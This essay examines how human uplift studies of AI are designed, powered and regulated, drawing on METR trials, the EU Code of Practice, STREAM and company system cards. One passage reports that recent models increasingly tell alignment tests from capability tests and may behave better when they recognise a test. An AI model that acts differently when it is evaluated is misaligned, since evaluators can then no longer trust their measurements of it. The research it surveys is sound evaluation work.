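Most of these problems are older than AI. Paskov and colleagues consider only one specific to language models, which is that the model may change during the study. They think the standard remedies from fields such as medicine are no longer enough for four others, which concern comparison groups, leaks, skill and expectations. Those remedies still largely work for the rest.

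Comparison groups are harder to define in human studies of AI than in drug trials, where one group can go without the drug. As one practitioner pointed out, programmers already had autocomplete before they had GitHub Copilot, so a study of Copilot measures what it adds to autocomplete. Some uplift studies give the comparison group only a search engine, while others give it access to human experts. Two sound studies of the same model could therefore report very different uplift.

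Researchers cannot give anyone a placebo chatbot, so participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations can affect the results. Someone who expects the AI to be brilliant may try harder or stop checking its answers. These effects belong in an estimate of what happens when people get a system, because real users and attackers have expectations too. But they can distort a comparison between a model tested in 2024 and another tested in 2026, because people's opinion of AI may have changed as much as the models did.

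Readers often cannot judge a study because they don't know how it was run. One practitioner complained that company reports may not reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something at length. The teams behind three of the 16 studies did not expect to publish, for commercial or security reasons. Giving full details only to selected readers would help regulators, but outside critics still could not check the result.

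Some remedies also conflict. A long study in a real workplace resembles ordinary use, but it gives participants more chances to swap tips or use forbidden tools. Supervising them in a room for a short study prevents this but makes the task less realistic. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rely on several studies with different designs. This is good advice, but few models are likely to be tested in even one human study.

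The interviews are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does. Only 16 of the 53 experts the team approached took part, and only one of those 16 worked for an AI company, although companies run many of the studies that affect releases.

### How many people a study needs

The practitioners' problems mostly concerned what a study measures and whom its result applies to, so Paskov and colleagues left out a further type of validity, which is whether the statistical evidence is strong enough to support the conclusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes it. When success is rare, weak statistical evidence may be the most serious problem.

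Suppose researchers expect a proportion p₁ of people to succeed without AI and want to detect a rise to p₂. The number of people they need in each arm is approximately

n ≈ (zα/2 + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The part in square brackets reflects how much results vary by chance. The two z values come from the normal distribution and depend on the error rates the researchers accept. Alpha (α) is the risk of finding a significant difference when AI has no effect. Beta (β) is the risk of missing a real effect, so power is 1 − β. In a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, α = 0.05 gives a zα/2 of 1.96. Power of 80% gives a zβ of 0.84.

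If AI doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, the calculation is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per arm. The number changes a great deal with the researchers' standards and the size of the effect:

| Success without and with AI | α | Power | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10% | 0.05 | 80% | about 430 |
| 5%, 10% | 0.05 | 95% | about 715 |
| 5%, 10% | 0.005 | 95% | about 1,090 |
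| 5%, 25% | 0.05 | 95% | about 77 |

The formula is rough at low success rates because the normal distribution describes small counts badly. With 77 people and a 5% success rate, researchers should expect only about four successes. A team planning a real trial would do better to simulate the trial many times, and might find that it needs more people.

A study of 110 people in two arms, the median size among the practitioners' studies, would have about a 17% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 5% to 10%. Many uplift studies reduce this problem by measuring grades or time, so every participant adds information, including those who fail. With 55 people per arm, such a study has about a 75% chance of detecting a difference in average scores equal to half their typical spread. Practitioners also suggested scoring the separate steps of a long task. But as with the graded attack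 plans, a higher score for partial progress may not mean more successful attacks.

### When a study finds no significant difference

If four people succeed in each arm of a trial with 75 people per arm, the uplift ratio is 1, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 3.9. That result rules out a fivefold effect but not a doubling. If AI doubled a 5% success rate, a trial of this size would fail to detect the effect nearly four times out of five. Active Site's laboratory trial was almost exactly this size, and its results were compatible with a similar range of effects.

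A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not prove safety. Small studies are more likely than large ones to miss a real effect, so a company that treats this finding as proof can improve its chances of passing by recruiting fewer people.

An equivalence test removes that incentive. Before the study, researchers choose a margin, the smallest uplift that would matter for safety. They assume the uplift is at least that large, and conclude that it is smaller only if the whole confidence interval falls below the margin. Strictly, this one-sided version is called a non-inferiority test, and it is enough for a safety claim because a drop in attackers' performance is not a safety concern.

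The imaginary trial passes with a fivefold margin but fails with a twofold margin, because its interval extends to 3.9. Researchers would need nearly 500 people per arm to have a 95% chance of excluding a rise from 5% to 10% if AI makes no difference.

An equivalence test protects against a study that is too small, but not against one that is badly run. If half the comparison group secretly used a chatbot, or if the AI arm barely used the model, the two arms would get similar results and the model might pass. Researchers could guard against this by adding a third arm that gets help from a human expert. If that arm does no better than the comparison group, the study probably could not have detected useful help from an AI either.

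The uplift ratio is also unstable when almost nobody succeeds without AI. Suppose a study has 75 people in each arm, and six succeed with AI. The ratio is 3 if two people succeed without AI, 6 if one does and infinite if nobody does. One lucky participant can therefore halve the apparent uplift. To avoid dividing by zero, analysts sometimes add half a success to each arm, which gives a ratio of 13. Adding a whole success would give 7, and there is no reason in the data to prefer either figure.

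The difference between the success rates is much steadier, at 5.3, 6.7 and 8 percentage points in the same three cases. It is also closer to what a regulator needs to know, since the number of additional successful attacks depends on this difference and on how many people try. Even with zero successes in a comparison group of 75, the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

### Strictness and the cost of each mistake

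Researchers disagree about how strict the statistics should be. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power and only lenient corrections when a study tests several outcomes. These corrections limit false alarms, which become more likely as a study tests more outcomes. A study that tests ten independent outcomes at α = 0.05 has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if AI affects none of them. A strict correction would divide the threshold by ten, to 0.005, which makes real effects harder to find.

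The *Principles and Guidelines* sets that same threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. It also gives reasons for caution about published research in general. Only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences show the same pattern when researchers test them on new data. In fields that require authors to share their data and code, about a quarter of articles contain nontrivial coding errors.

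Researchers need larger studies to use a stricter significance threshold without missing more real effects. A trial with 77 people per arm has about a 5% chance of missing a rise from 5% to 25% at α = 0.05, but about a 21% chance at α = 0.005.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* avoids this choice by emphasising description over hypothesis tests. The *Principles and Guidelines* partly avoids it by giving more weight to estimates with confidence intervals and degrees of evidence than to whether a result is statistically significant.

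Much of the dispute depends on who is making the claim. A threshold of 0.005 protects readers from a scientist who claims too readily that AI helps novices. If a regulator required the same threshold before calling a model dangerous, the threshold would protect the developer, who could release the model unless the evidence of uplift was very strong. Applying the strict standard to the developer's claim that uplift is below the margin would serve the public better. The regulator could then impose precautions based on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence to lift them.

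### Developers who will not work without AI

A larger sample does not help if certain kinds of people or tasks are missing from it. METR ran into this problem when it followed up its 2025 trial, in which AI had slowed experienced programmers down. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. As before, METR randomly decided whether a developer could use AI for each task.

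METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new developers (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. An increasing number of developers had declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of the developers surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason.

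One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

A few missing tasks can completely change a study's result. A developer might have ten tasks, eight of which take two hours each with or without AI. The other two take 20 hours each without AI and two hours each with it. AI therefore reduces the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the study will show no effect. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

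AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in the value of work done, and argues that these can differ substantially. Suppose a programmer spends eight hours a day fixing bugs, at two hours each. AI makes this work 1.25 times as fast and cuts the time to build a prototype from ten hours to two. If a prototype is worth one and a half bug fixes, the programmer now gets the most value by building four prototypes a day. The uplift is then 1.25 on the old task, 5 on the new one and 1.5 in value. Attackers might likewise switch to whatever method AI makes easiest, and a study of their old method would not detect the change.

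METR considered other designs, all with drawbacks. If each developer worked either always or never with AI, nobody could withhold particular tasks, but more people would probably refuse to join. Questionnaires are easier to run but depend on people's impressions. In a survey METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers gave median estimates that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the effect is that large, and the programmers in its 2025 trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

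METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot, published in November, that avoids both refusals and withheld tasks. The researchers randomly assigned every participant one of two AI models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

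The task also left plenty of room for a better model to help, unlike the outcome in Hua's study of merged code. But the pilot covered only one task, so it is weak evidence about research in general, and it does not show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

According to the forum post *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, the 2025 comparison is unlikely to be repeated because programmers now use AI so widely. That is probably true of programming but less clearly true of laboratory biology, where novices have no established way of working with AI to give up, and 76 people accepted places in Active Site's internet-only arm. Safety researchers have used comparisons with people who have no AI most often in biology, and such comparisons may remain possible there for longest.

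### Participants who secretly use AI

Some participants who agree to work without AI may use it anyway, since anyone with a phone can get a chatbot. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect far more cheating than in drug trials, where patients in the comparison group usually cannot get the drug.

Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% with it, an uplift ratio of 3. If 30% of the comparison group secretly use AI and benefit as much as the AI arm, that group's success rate rises to 16%, and the ratio falls to about 1.9. In a study of misuse, such cheating makes the system look safer than it is.

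Online studies are especially vulnerable to cheating because researchers cannot see what other tools participants are using. In a study of persuasion or loneliness, a participant who pastes the questionnaire into a chatbot submits a model's prediction of how a person would feel. The study then becomes partly a simulation without the researchers knowing it. A larger sample would make the result look more precise without making it more accurate.

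Practitioners suggested giving participants restricted laptops, blocking websites and keeping the groups apart so that people cannot share advice. Researchers could also offer an amnesty after the study, letting participants admit to breaking the rules without a penalty. The answers would help researchers estimate how much cheating occurred, but removing everyone who confesses could introduce a new bias. If the people who cheated in the comparison group were mostly those who were struggling, the people left in it would be unusually able, and AI's effect would look too small. Researchers should therefore report the result both with and without the participants who confessed.

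Paying participants a bonus for success encourages them to try as hard as a determined attacker would, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

### Safe tasks in place of dangerous ones

Even a well-supervised study is unreliable if its proxy task is too unlike the dangerous one. One practitioner worried that the simulated networks in a cybersecurity study might not resemble real ones, in which case "who cares about the uplift that’s given?" A realistic proxy still covers only one route to the harm, and another practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others. This matters for much of the existing research, since seven of the 16 studies dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse.

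The practitioners propose checking the proxy before the study begins. Researchers would ask specialists, and the people who will use the result, whether the safe task resembles the dangerous one closely enough. They would also record in advance what they expect different results to mean. It would then be harder for a developer who had approved the proxy to dismiss an alarming result as unrealistic, or for a critic who had approved it to dismiss a reassuring one.

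Such a check depends on the specialists' judgement, and virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do in Active Site's trial. Comparing the tasks step by step would probably be more reliable than judging their overall similarity. For each step, specialists could note the skill it requires and where a beginner is likely to fail. A proxy that shares nine of ten steps with the dangerous task can still mislead if the missing step is the one that stops most people.

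Testers could partly check how similar the two tasks are without participants, by asking the model for help with both under secure conditions. If it gives good advice on the safe task but refuses or makes mistakes on the dangerous one, the study will overstate the help an attacker would get. If its advice is equally good on both, the tasks are similar in that respect, but people might still find one much harder to carry out.

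### Whether model-only tests are more reliable

A regulator who rejects human studies for these faults will usually have to rely on model-only tests, so it is fair to judge those tests by the same standards.

Model-only tests allow much larger samples than human studies. A tester can run a benchmark thousands of times on a fixed version of a model, and others can often repeat the test. The score still has a margin of error. If a model correctly answers 45 of 50 questions, and those questions are a fair sample of the ones that matter, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. But the tester can narrow that interval by writing more questions, which is usually easier than recruiting more novices.

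That interval describes only the model's answers. It does not include the error from using those answers to predict what people will achieve. That error was about 60 percentage points when the British study asked people to name the condition behind their symptoms. Although a human trial may give a very wide interval, that interval describes the effect on people.

Model-only tests have trouble with construct validity too. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. It found that project maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Such a benchmark may give almost the same score every time and still overstate how useful an agent is.

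METR's best-known measure has attracted similar criticism. A model's "time horizon" is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample. The measure involves no users, but it depends on human times, so it can have the same sampling problems as a human study. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

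Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, much as people do when they know researchers are watching. In November 2026, METR published a comparison of 36 capability tests with 19 alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model that recognises an alignment test might behave better than it would elsewhere. Repeating the test would make the measurement more precise but would not remove this bias.

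## What laws, companies and research venues now ask for

The main laws and codes for advanced AI tell developers to evaluate their models or report their evaluations, but largely let them choose the method. Human studies are one of several options, and companies have used them unevenly.

Researchers have written advice for companies that choose to run a human study. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials on any subject.

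| Body or document | Position on human studies | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Lists them among "examples of model evaluation methods" | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Require developers to report their evaluations publicly | Binding |
| UK AI Security Institute | Uses them in its own testing | No regulation to enforce |
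| STREAM | Advises companies on what to disclose about them | Voluntary |
| *Principles and Guidelines* | Explains how to design, report and review trials | Voluntary, not yet validated |
| NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | Asks authors how they treated participants | Condition of submission |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models on the market. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet those duties. Following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, says in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) that companies may also comply in other ways. The Commission was due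 to begin enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, commits companies that sign the Code to "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The methods must suit the model and the risk. Human uplift studies are only one of the examples, which also include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations, so a company can follow the Code without running a human study. Because of the "and/or", a company can also assess what its model can do without measuring the model's effect on anyone.

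A regulator could still argue that some companies need a trial. The Code describes biological risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and manipulation as the distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, so both descriptions are about people. Companies will often have to use state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. If a randomised trial is the most advanced way to test whether the barriers have fallen, a company whose benchmarks cannot rule out the risk would seem to need one.

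But the Code also recognises cheaper methods that achieve equal or better safety, and calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. Companies must define their risk levels by what a model can do, and may also include estimates of harm. The regulator's argument is therefore strongest against a company that claims its model gives novices no serious help. A company that assumes its model does help novices, and adds safeguards accordingly, has less need to measure how much it helps.

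The Code also lets companies reuse parts of an earlier risk assessment that still apply, though they must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. They can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the assessed one on benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, apart from minor differences. The company must also foresee no materially different way for harm to occur, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

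A company could therefore run a human study on its best model and rely on the result for a smaller, cheaper version. This resembles the proposal to run human studies periodically and use cheaper tests in between. Relying on the earlier result makes sense for biological misuse, where a model that knows less will usually help less. It is riskier for persuasion or dependence, because a smaller model trained to be warmer might affect its users more despite scoring lower on every benchmark. The rule about other known differences should cover such a change, but only if the company realises that warmth matters.

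The Code's quality standards fit model-only tests better than human studies. Evaluations must have internal validity, which companies can demonstrate through measures such as adequate sample sizes and statistical power. They must also have external validity, but the Code defines this as how well results represent "model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A benchmark could meet that definition and still fail to predict what people achieve with the model.

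The suggested qualifications for evaluators also concern knowledge of the risk and of AI testing, and do not mention experience of experiments on people. Evaluators should have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and the Code lists at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most methods. A short planning study might fit, but participants in Active Site's laboratory trial worked for eight weeks, not counting preparation or analysis. The Code allows for methods that need longer, but a company in a hurry has a reason to choose a faster one.

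The Code requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about, which would improve human studies of misuse. A company that studied untrained students and then made claims about skilled attackers would have trouble meeting this requirement. It would need to recruit more skilled people or teach its participants to use the model well.

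The Code also suggests that companies gather evidence outside formal evaluations by using interviews and surveys to investigate how models affect people, "including vulnerable groups", and by supporting academic research after release. Companies must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. This access would help researchers study misuse without the model refusing their participants' requests. It would not fully solve the problem of models changing during a study, because the Code does not require companies to keep a version available until the study ends.

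The EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules, will learn more about any human study than the public will. Companies must send it all the relevant results, explain how they ran and scored each test, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. They have to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They must update their report if new developments suggest that their assessment was materially inaccurate. One such development could be an outside trial showing that people gained far more from a model than expected from its benchmark results.

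### American states and the British institute

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require public reporting, which makes it easier to scrutinise a human study that a company has run but gives companies little reason to run one. It could also discourage them from running a study that might produce an embarrassing result. Requiring companies to explain why they ran no human study would reduce the incentive to avoid one, without forcing them to run a useless trial.

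Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, included uplift studies in its published methods from the start. Its choice of methods may influence companies, but it cannot make them run a human study because, as the chairs of the EU chapter pointed out, it has no regulation to enforce.

### What companies run

In 2025, few companies ran trials with people to test whether their models gave serious help with a weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July. It credited Anthropic with one trial and the other six (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI) with none.

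The count presumably covered only recent models, because OpenAI had used human studies before. Its 2024 system card for GPT-4o describes a test of how much the model improved biology experts' and novices' answers to questions relevant to creating a biological threat. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach the company's medium-risk threshold.

Anthropic's trial was one of its small planning studies. Each group had eight to ten people and up to two days for the work. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Two outside firms supplied the participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic published the group size in its system card, where the Future of Life Institute found it, but Vaccaro and colleagues' review omits it.

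Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers ten kinds of biological test, including these trials and expert red-teaming. From the results as a whole, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help to people with basic scientific training. It therefore chose its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for that model, which it later described as "a precautionary decision". This was a sensible way to use a trial too small to show that a model is safe.

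Human studies have continued to appear in Anthropic's system cards, alongside other tests:

| Model | Human study or other evidence | Decision on biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Experts and novices answering questions | Below OpenAI's medium threshold |
| Claude Opus 4 | Trials of planning an attack | Stricter safeguards, as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Voluntary automated tests only | No new evaluations required |
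| Claude Opus 4.6 | Trial of creative biology | Same level of safeguards as Opus 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Two trials, on virology and a catastrophic scenario | Threshold for known weapons probably crossed |

The table shows which evidence accompanied each decision, but not how much the human studies influenced it. Anthropic says only that the testing as a whole "informed" the safeguards for Opus 4.6. The contents list of that model's card includes the creative biology trial with several other biological tests, and the card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a virology trial with computer-based tests and red-teaming.

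This influence may have become harder to judge in 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under a new version of its safety policy, adopted in February. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the results, says the new policy puts less emphasis on thresholds that a model either crosses or doesn't, and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's card for the model lists two human trials alongside expert red-teaming and automated tests. An overall assessment can make better use of an uncertain result than a threshold can, but it is harder for an outsider to check. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion without the trials.

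### Reasons for leaving human studies out

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains why Opus 4.1 received lighter testing. The company's policy at the time required new evaluations if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one tested. A model met this standard if automated tests in risky fields showed an improvement equivalent to at least four times the computing power, or if six months of improvements in training and in ways of using the model had accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic ran only voluntary automated tests.

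That is reasonable for a small update, since a new trial would probably be expensive and add little. The six-month rule also accounts for gradual improvements that no single update would reveal. But both conditions concern only the model and how developers draw out its abilities. If novices became much better at using chatbots, the same model might give them more help, and neither condition would detect the change.

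Anthropic also judged Claude Opus 5 by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5. It concluded that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical and biological risk, and applied the same safeguards as for an earlier model, Opus 4.8. This conclusion can be no more reliable than the evidence about Mythos 5. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

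This second statement is about people who differ greatly from the novices in most trials, so a trial with untrained students would do little to help check it. Planning studies with trained biologists come closer, but they do not show what a well-funded team could achieve in a laboratory.

A company may need less evidence from human studies for hacking. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its safety policy. If a model can carry out dangerous attacks by itself, a company does not have to show that people can carry them out with the model's help before adding safeguards. It would need evidence from human studies to argue that ordinary users could do little with the same abilities.

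OpenAI's *Safety overview* of Astra also describes how the model responds to difficult requests taken from real use and from human red-teamers, who tested the model and were not themselves studied. The overview adds that Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. OpenAI can establish this without a human study, but it would not be enough to show that teenagers are better off.

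Google relied on expert ratings for biological risk, but its researchers studied manipulation with human participants in the large online experiments that Akbulut and colleagues described. A company can evidently recruit many people for an online study that lasts minutes, but laboratory work is much harder to fit in before a release.

### Whether STREAM covers human studies

Even when companies run human studies, readers often cannot tell how they ran them. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to decide what a report on chemical and biological tests should contain. Their standard, STREAM, has 28 criteria, and a report gets one point for each it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The criteria cover, for example, how a company scored its test, what result would have changed its conclusion, and how long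 its staff had to consider the results before release.

STREAM's 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues designed for benchmarks, don't cover randomised trials of this kind, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on reporting human studies. The *Principles and Guidelines* says that STREAM "explicitly excludes" such trials, which is true only of the criteria. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to be useful for human studies too, though they warn that meeting them is not enough and that some might be unnecessary or need changes. Because STREAM has no way to score human studies, a company could get full marks for its benchmarks and still describe its human trial badly.

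The appendix draws on interviews with people who had run such studies. It advises companies to disclose:

- how they chose and designed the task, and whether they consulted specialists;
- how they recruited participants, and what they mean by a word such as "novice";
- what the study was large enough to detect;
- how they stopped participants from sharing advice or secretly using AI;
- what experience and training participants had with AI, and which models and safeguards they used.

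Some of the interviewees' warnings apply directly to company studies. Companies sometimes recruit their own employees, who may be more skilled with technology than many attackers, or only people with a security clearance, who may know more about the subject. Participants who share a laboratory can contaminate equipment and ruin each other's work, so their results may not be independent. Many interviewees also considered written plans and other computer-based tasks "highly dubious" substitutes for a realistic attack. This criticism is serious because companies have relied heavily on such tasks, but there were few interviewees and the alternative is far more expensive.

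Better reporting would not by itself give a human study more influence. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a company raises its risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model increases novices' success by 30 percentage points. The company could measure an increase of 50 points and still leave the risk level unchanged if only two conditions held. But the company would have stated the rule beforehand, so readers could object to the rule itself.

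Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as exactly where participants went wrong in planning an attack. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would confirm in the company's report that it had received them.

### Guidelines as a test of quality

The *Principles and Guidelines* goes further than STREAM by covering the design of a trial as well as the report. It also gives a template for stating the result, which covers who took part, what AI access they had, how much difference it made, what the comparison was and how long the study lasted. For Active Site's trial, that might read: "Among novices attempting three laboratory tasks, access to mid-2025 language models multiplied the completion rate by an estimated 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks."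 This wording is clumsy, but it makes clear that the result doesn't prove that AI doesn't help novices.

The guidelines also rank trials by how easily others can check them. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. At the next, they share their data and materials. Above that, an independent party verifies their claims, and at the highest level, other researchers repeat the analysis or the study. Researchers at the lowest level should make more cautious claims. Many company trials would probably stay near that level, because companies have commercial and security reasons not to share their materials.

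Funders, journals and policymakers could use the 33 guidelines to review studies, but nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow them are better. The paper recommends expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses them for funding or policy decisions. It would therefore be premature for a regulator to make them compulsory. The paper compares them to open-science guidelines that researchers proposed in 2015 and substantially revised in 2025, after thousands of journals and organisations had adopted them. At that pace, a mature standard for AI trials would arrive in the mid-2030s.

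Regulators could adopt the least controversial guidelines sooner, such as those on stating the main outcome in advance and reporting the exact model version. According to the paper, partial adoption carries risks because its guidelines depend on one another. For example, registering a plan in advance gives little protection if researchers need not report every planned outcome. But a few well-chosen rules would still be better than leaving readers unaware of how many people took part in a trial.

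### Conferences, funders and ethics boards

Machine learning conferences have mostly worked on making computational research easier to repeat. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and McCaslin and colleagues report that similar standards have spread widely among conferences. Conferences that use them ask authors to describe their models, data, code and procedures. In its checklist, NeurIPS has also asked authors who study people to report the instructions and pay they gave participants, and whether an ethics board approved the work. These rules cover how to conduct and report a human study once researchers have decided to run one.

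It is hard to say whether reviewers welcome these studies, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of how safety papers with and without them fare in peer review. McKee found that about 9% of papers at the AAAI and NeurIPS conferences had human data, but that figure covers AI research in general and predates most of the trials discussed here. It also doesn't show how many human studies the conferences rejected.

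There are some signs that reviewers and funders are interested in such trials. In 2026, the *Principles and Guidelines* appeared at a workshop on AI governance at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference, and the paper is about how to run trials, so this is only weak evidence that reviewers would accept the trials themselves. Somebody paid for Active Site's large, expensive trial, so at least some funders consider such work worthwhile, but this does not show how often others decline to fund it.

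For studies of dangerous topics, McCaslin and colleagues recommend asking an ethics board to review the plan and setting up a separate group of expert advisers. Both are useful because an ethics board mainly protects participants, for instance from harmful chemicals or a manipulative chatbot, while biosecurity experts can judge whether the results would help an attacker. Approval from either group doesn't mean that the study is large enough or measures the right thing.

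### The comparison with medicine

Drug regulators generally expect a company to test a new drug on people before selling it, because good results in cells and animals often fail to predict what happens to patients. The main argument for human studies of AI is similar, since a chatbot's exam score also failed to predict how well people used its medical advice.

Medicine also has established rules for such trials. McCaslin and colleagues list separate guidance on planning a trial, on the statistics regulators expect and on reporting the results. AI researchers are now adapting this guidance, but no regulator requires the trials, so their advice improves only the studies that companies choose to run.

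Medical regulators do not require a large new trial for every product. Instead of running one, the maker of a generic drug can usually show that the generic delivers the same active ingredient to the body in the same way as the original. Flu vaccine makers regularly update their vaccines without repeating the largest trials. The EU Code's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models follows similar reasoning. But the rule for generic drugs relies on a well-tested link between the amount of a drug in the blood and its effect on the patient. Researchers have not established a comparable link between a model's benchmark scores and its effects on users, so similar scores are weaker evidence than similar blood levels.

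Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions and doses. People use a general-purpose chatbot for homework, divorce advice and programming, and no single trial could cover all of these. The comparison with drugs works better for an AI product with a stated purpose, such as advising patients. Medical researchers have reporting guidelines for trials of clinical AI, one of which adds 14 items to the usual checklist. The *Principles and Guidelines* warns that these reporting guidelines assume a fixed product and established regulators, neither of which is typical of chatbots.

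Whether an AI study resembles a drug trial also depends on the kind of harm. In a drug trial, researchers can watch for side effects in the people who take the drug. Trials of persuasion or dependence are similar because the AI might harm the participants themselves. Trials of biological misuse differ because the victims of a real attack would be strangers, and researchers have to replace the attack with a harmless task. Medicine has no close equivalent of an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without any user asking it to.

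Medicine also shows that requiring trials is not enough if companies can hide the results. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. An AI company that had to run human studies but could choose which results to publish could hide evidence of risk in the same way.
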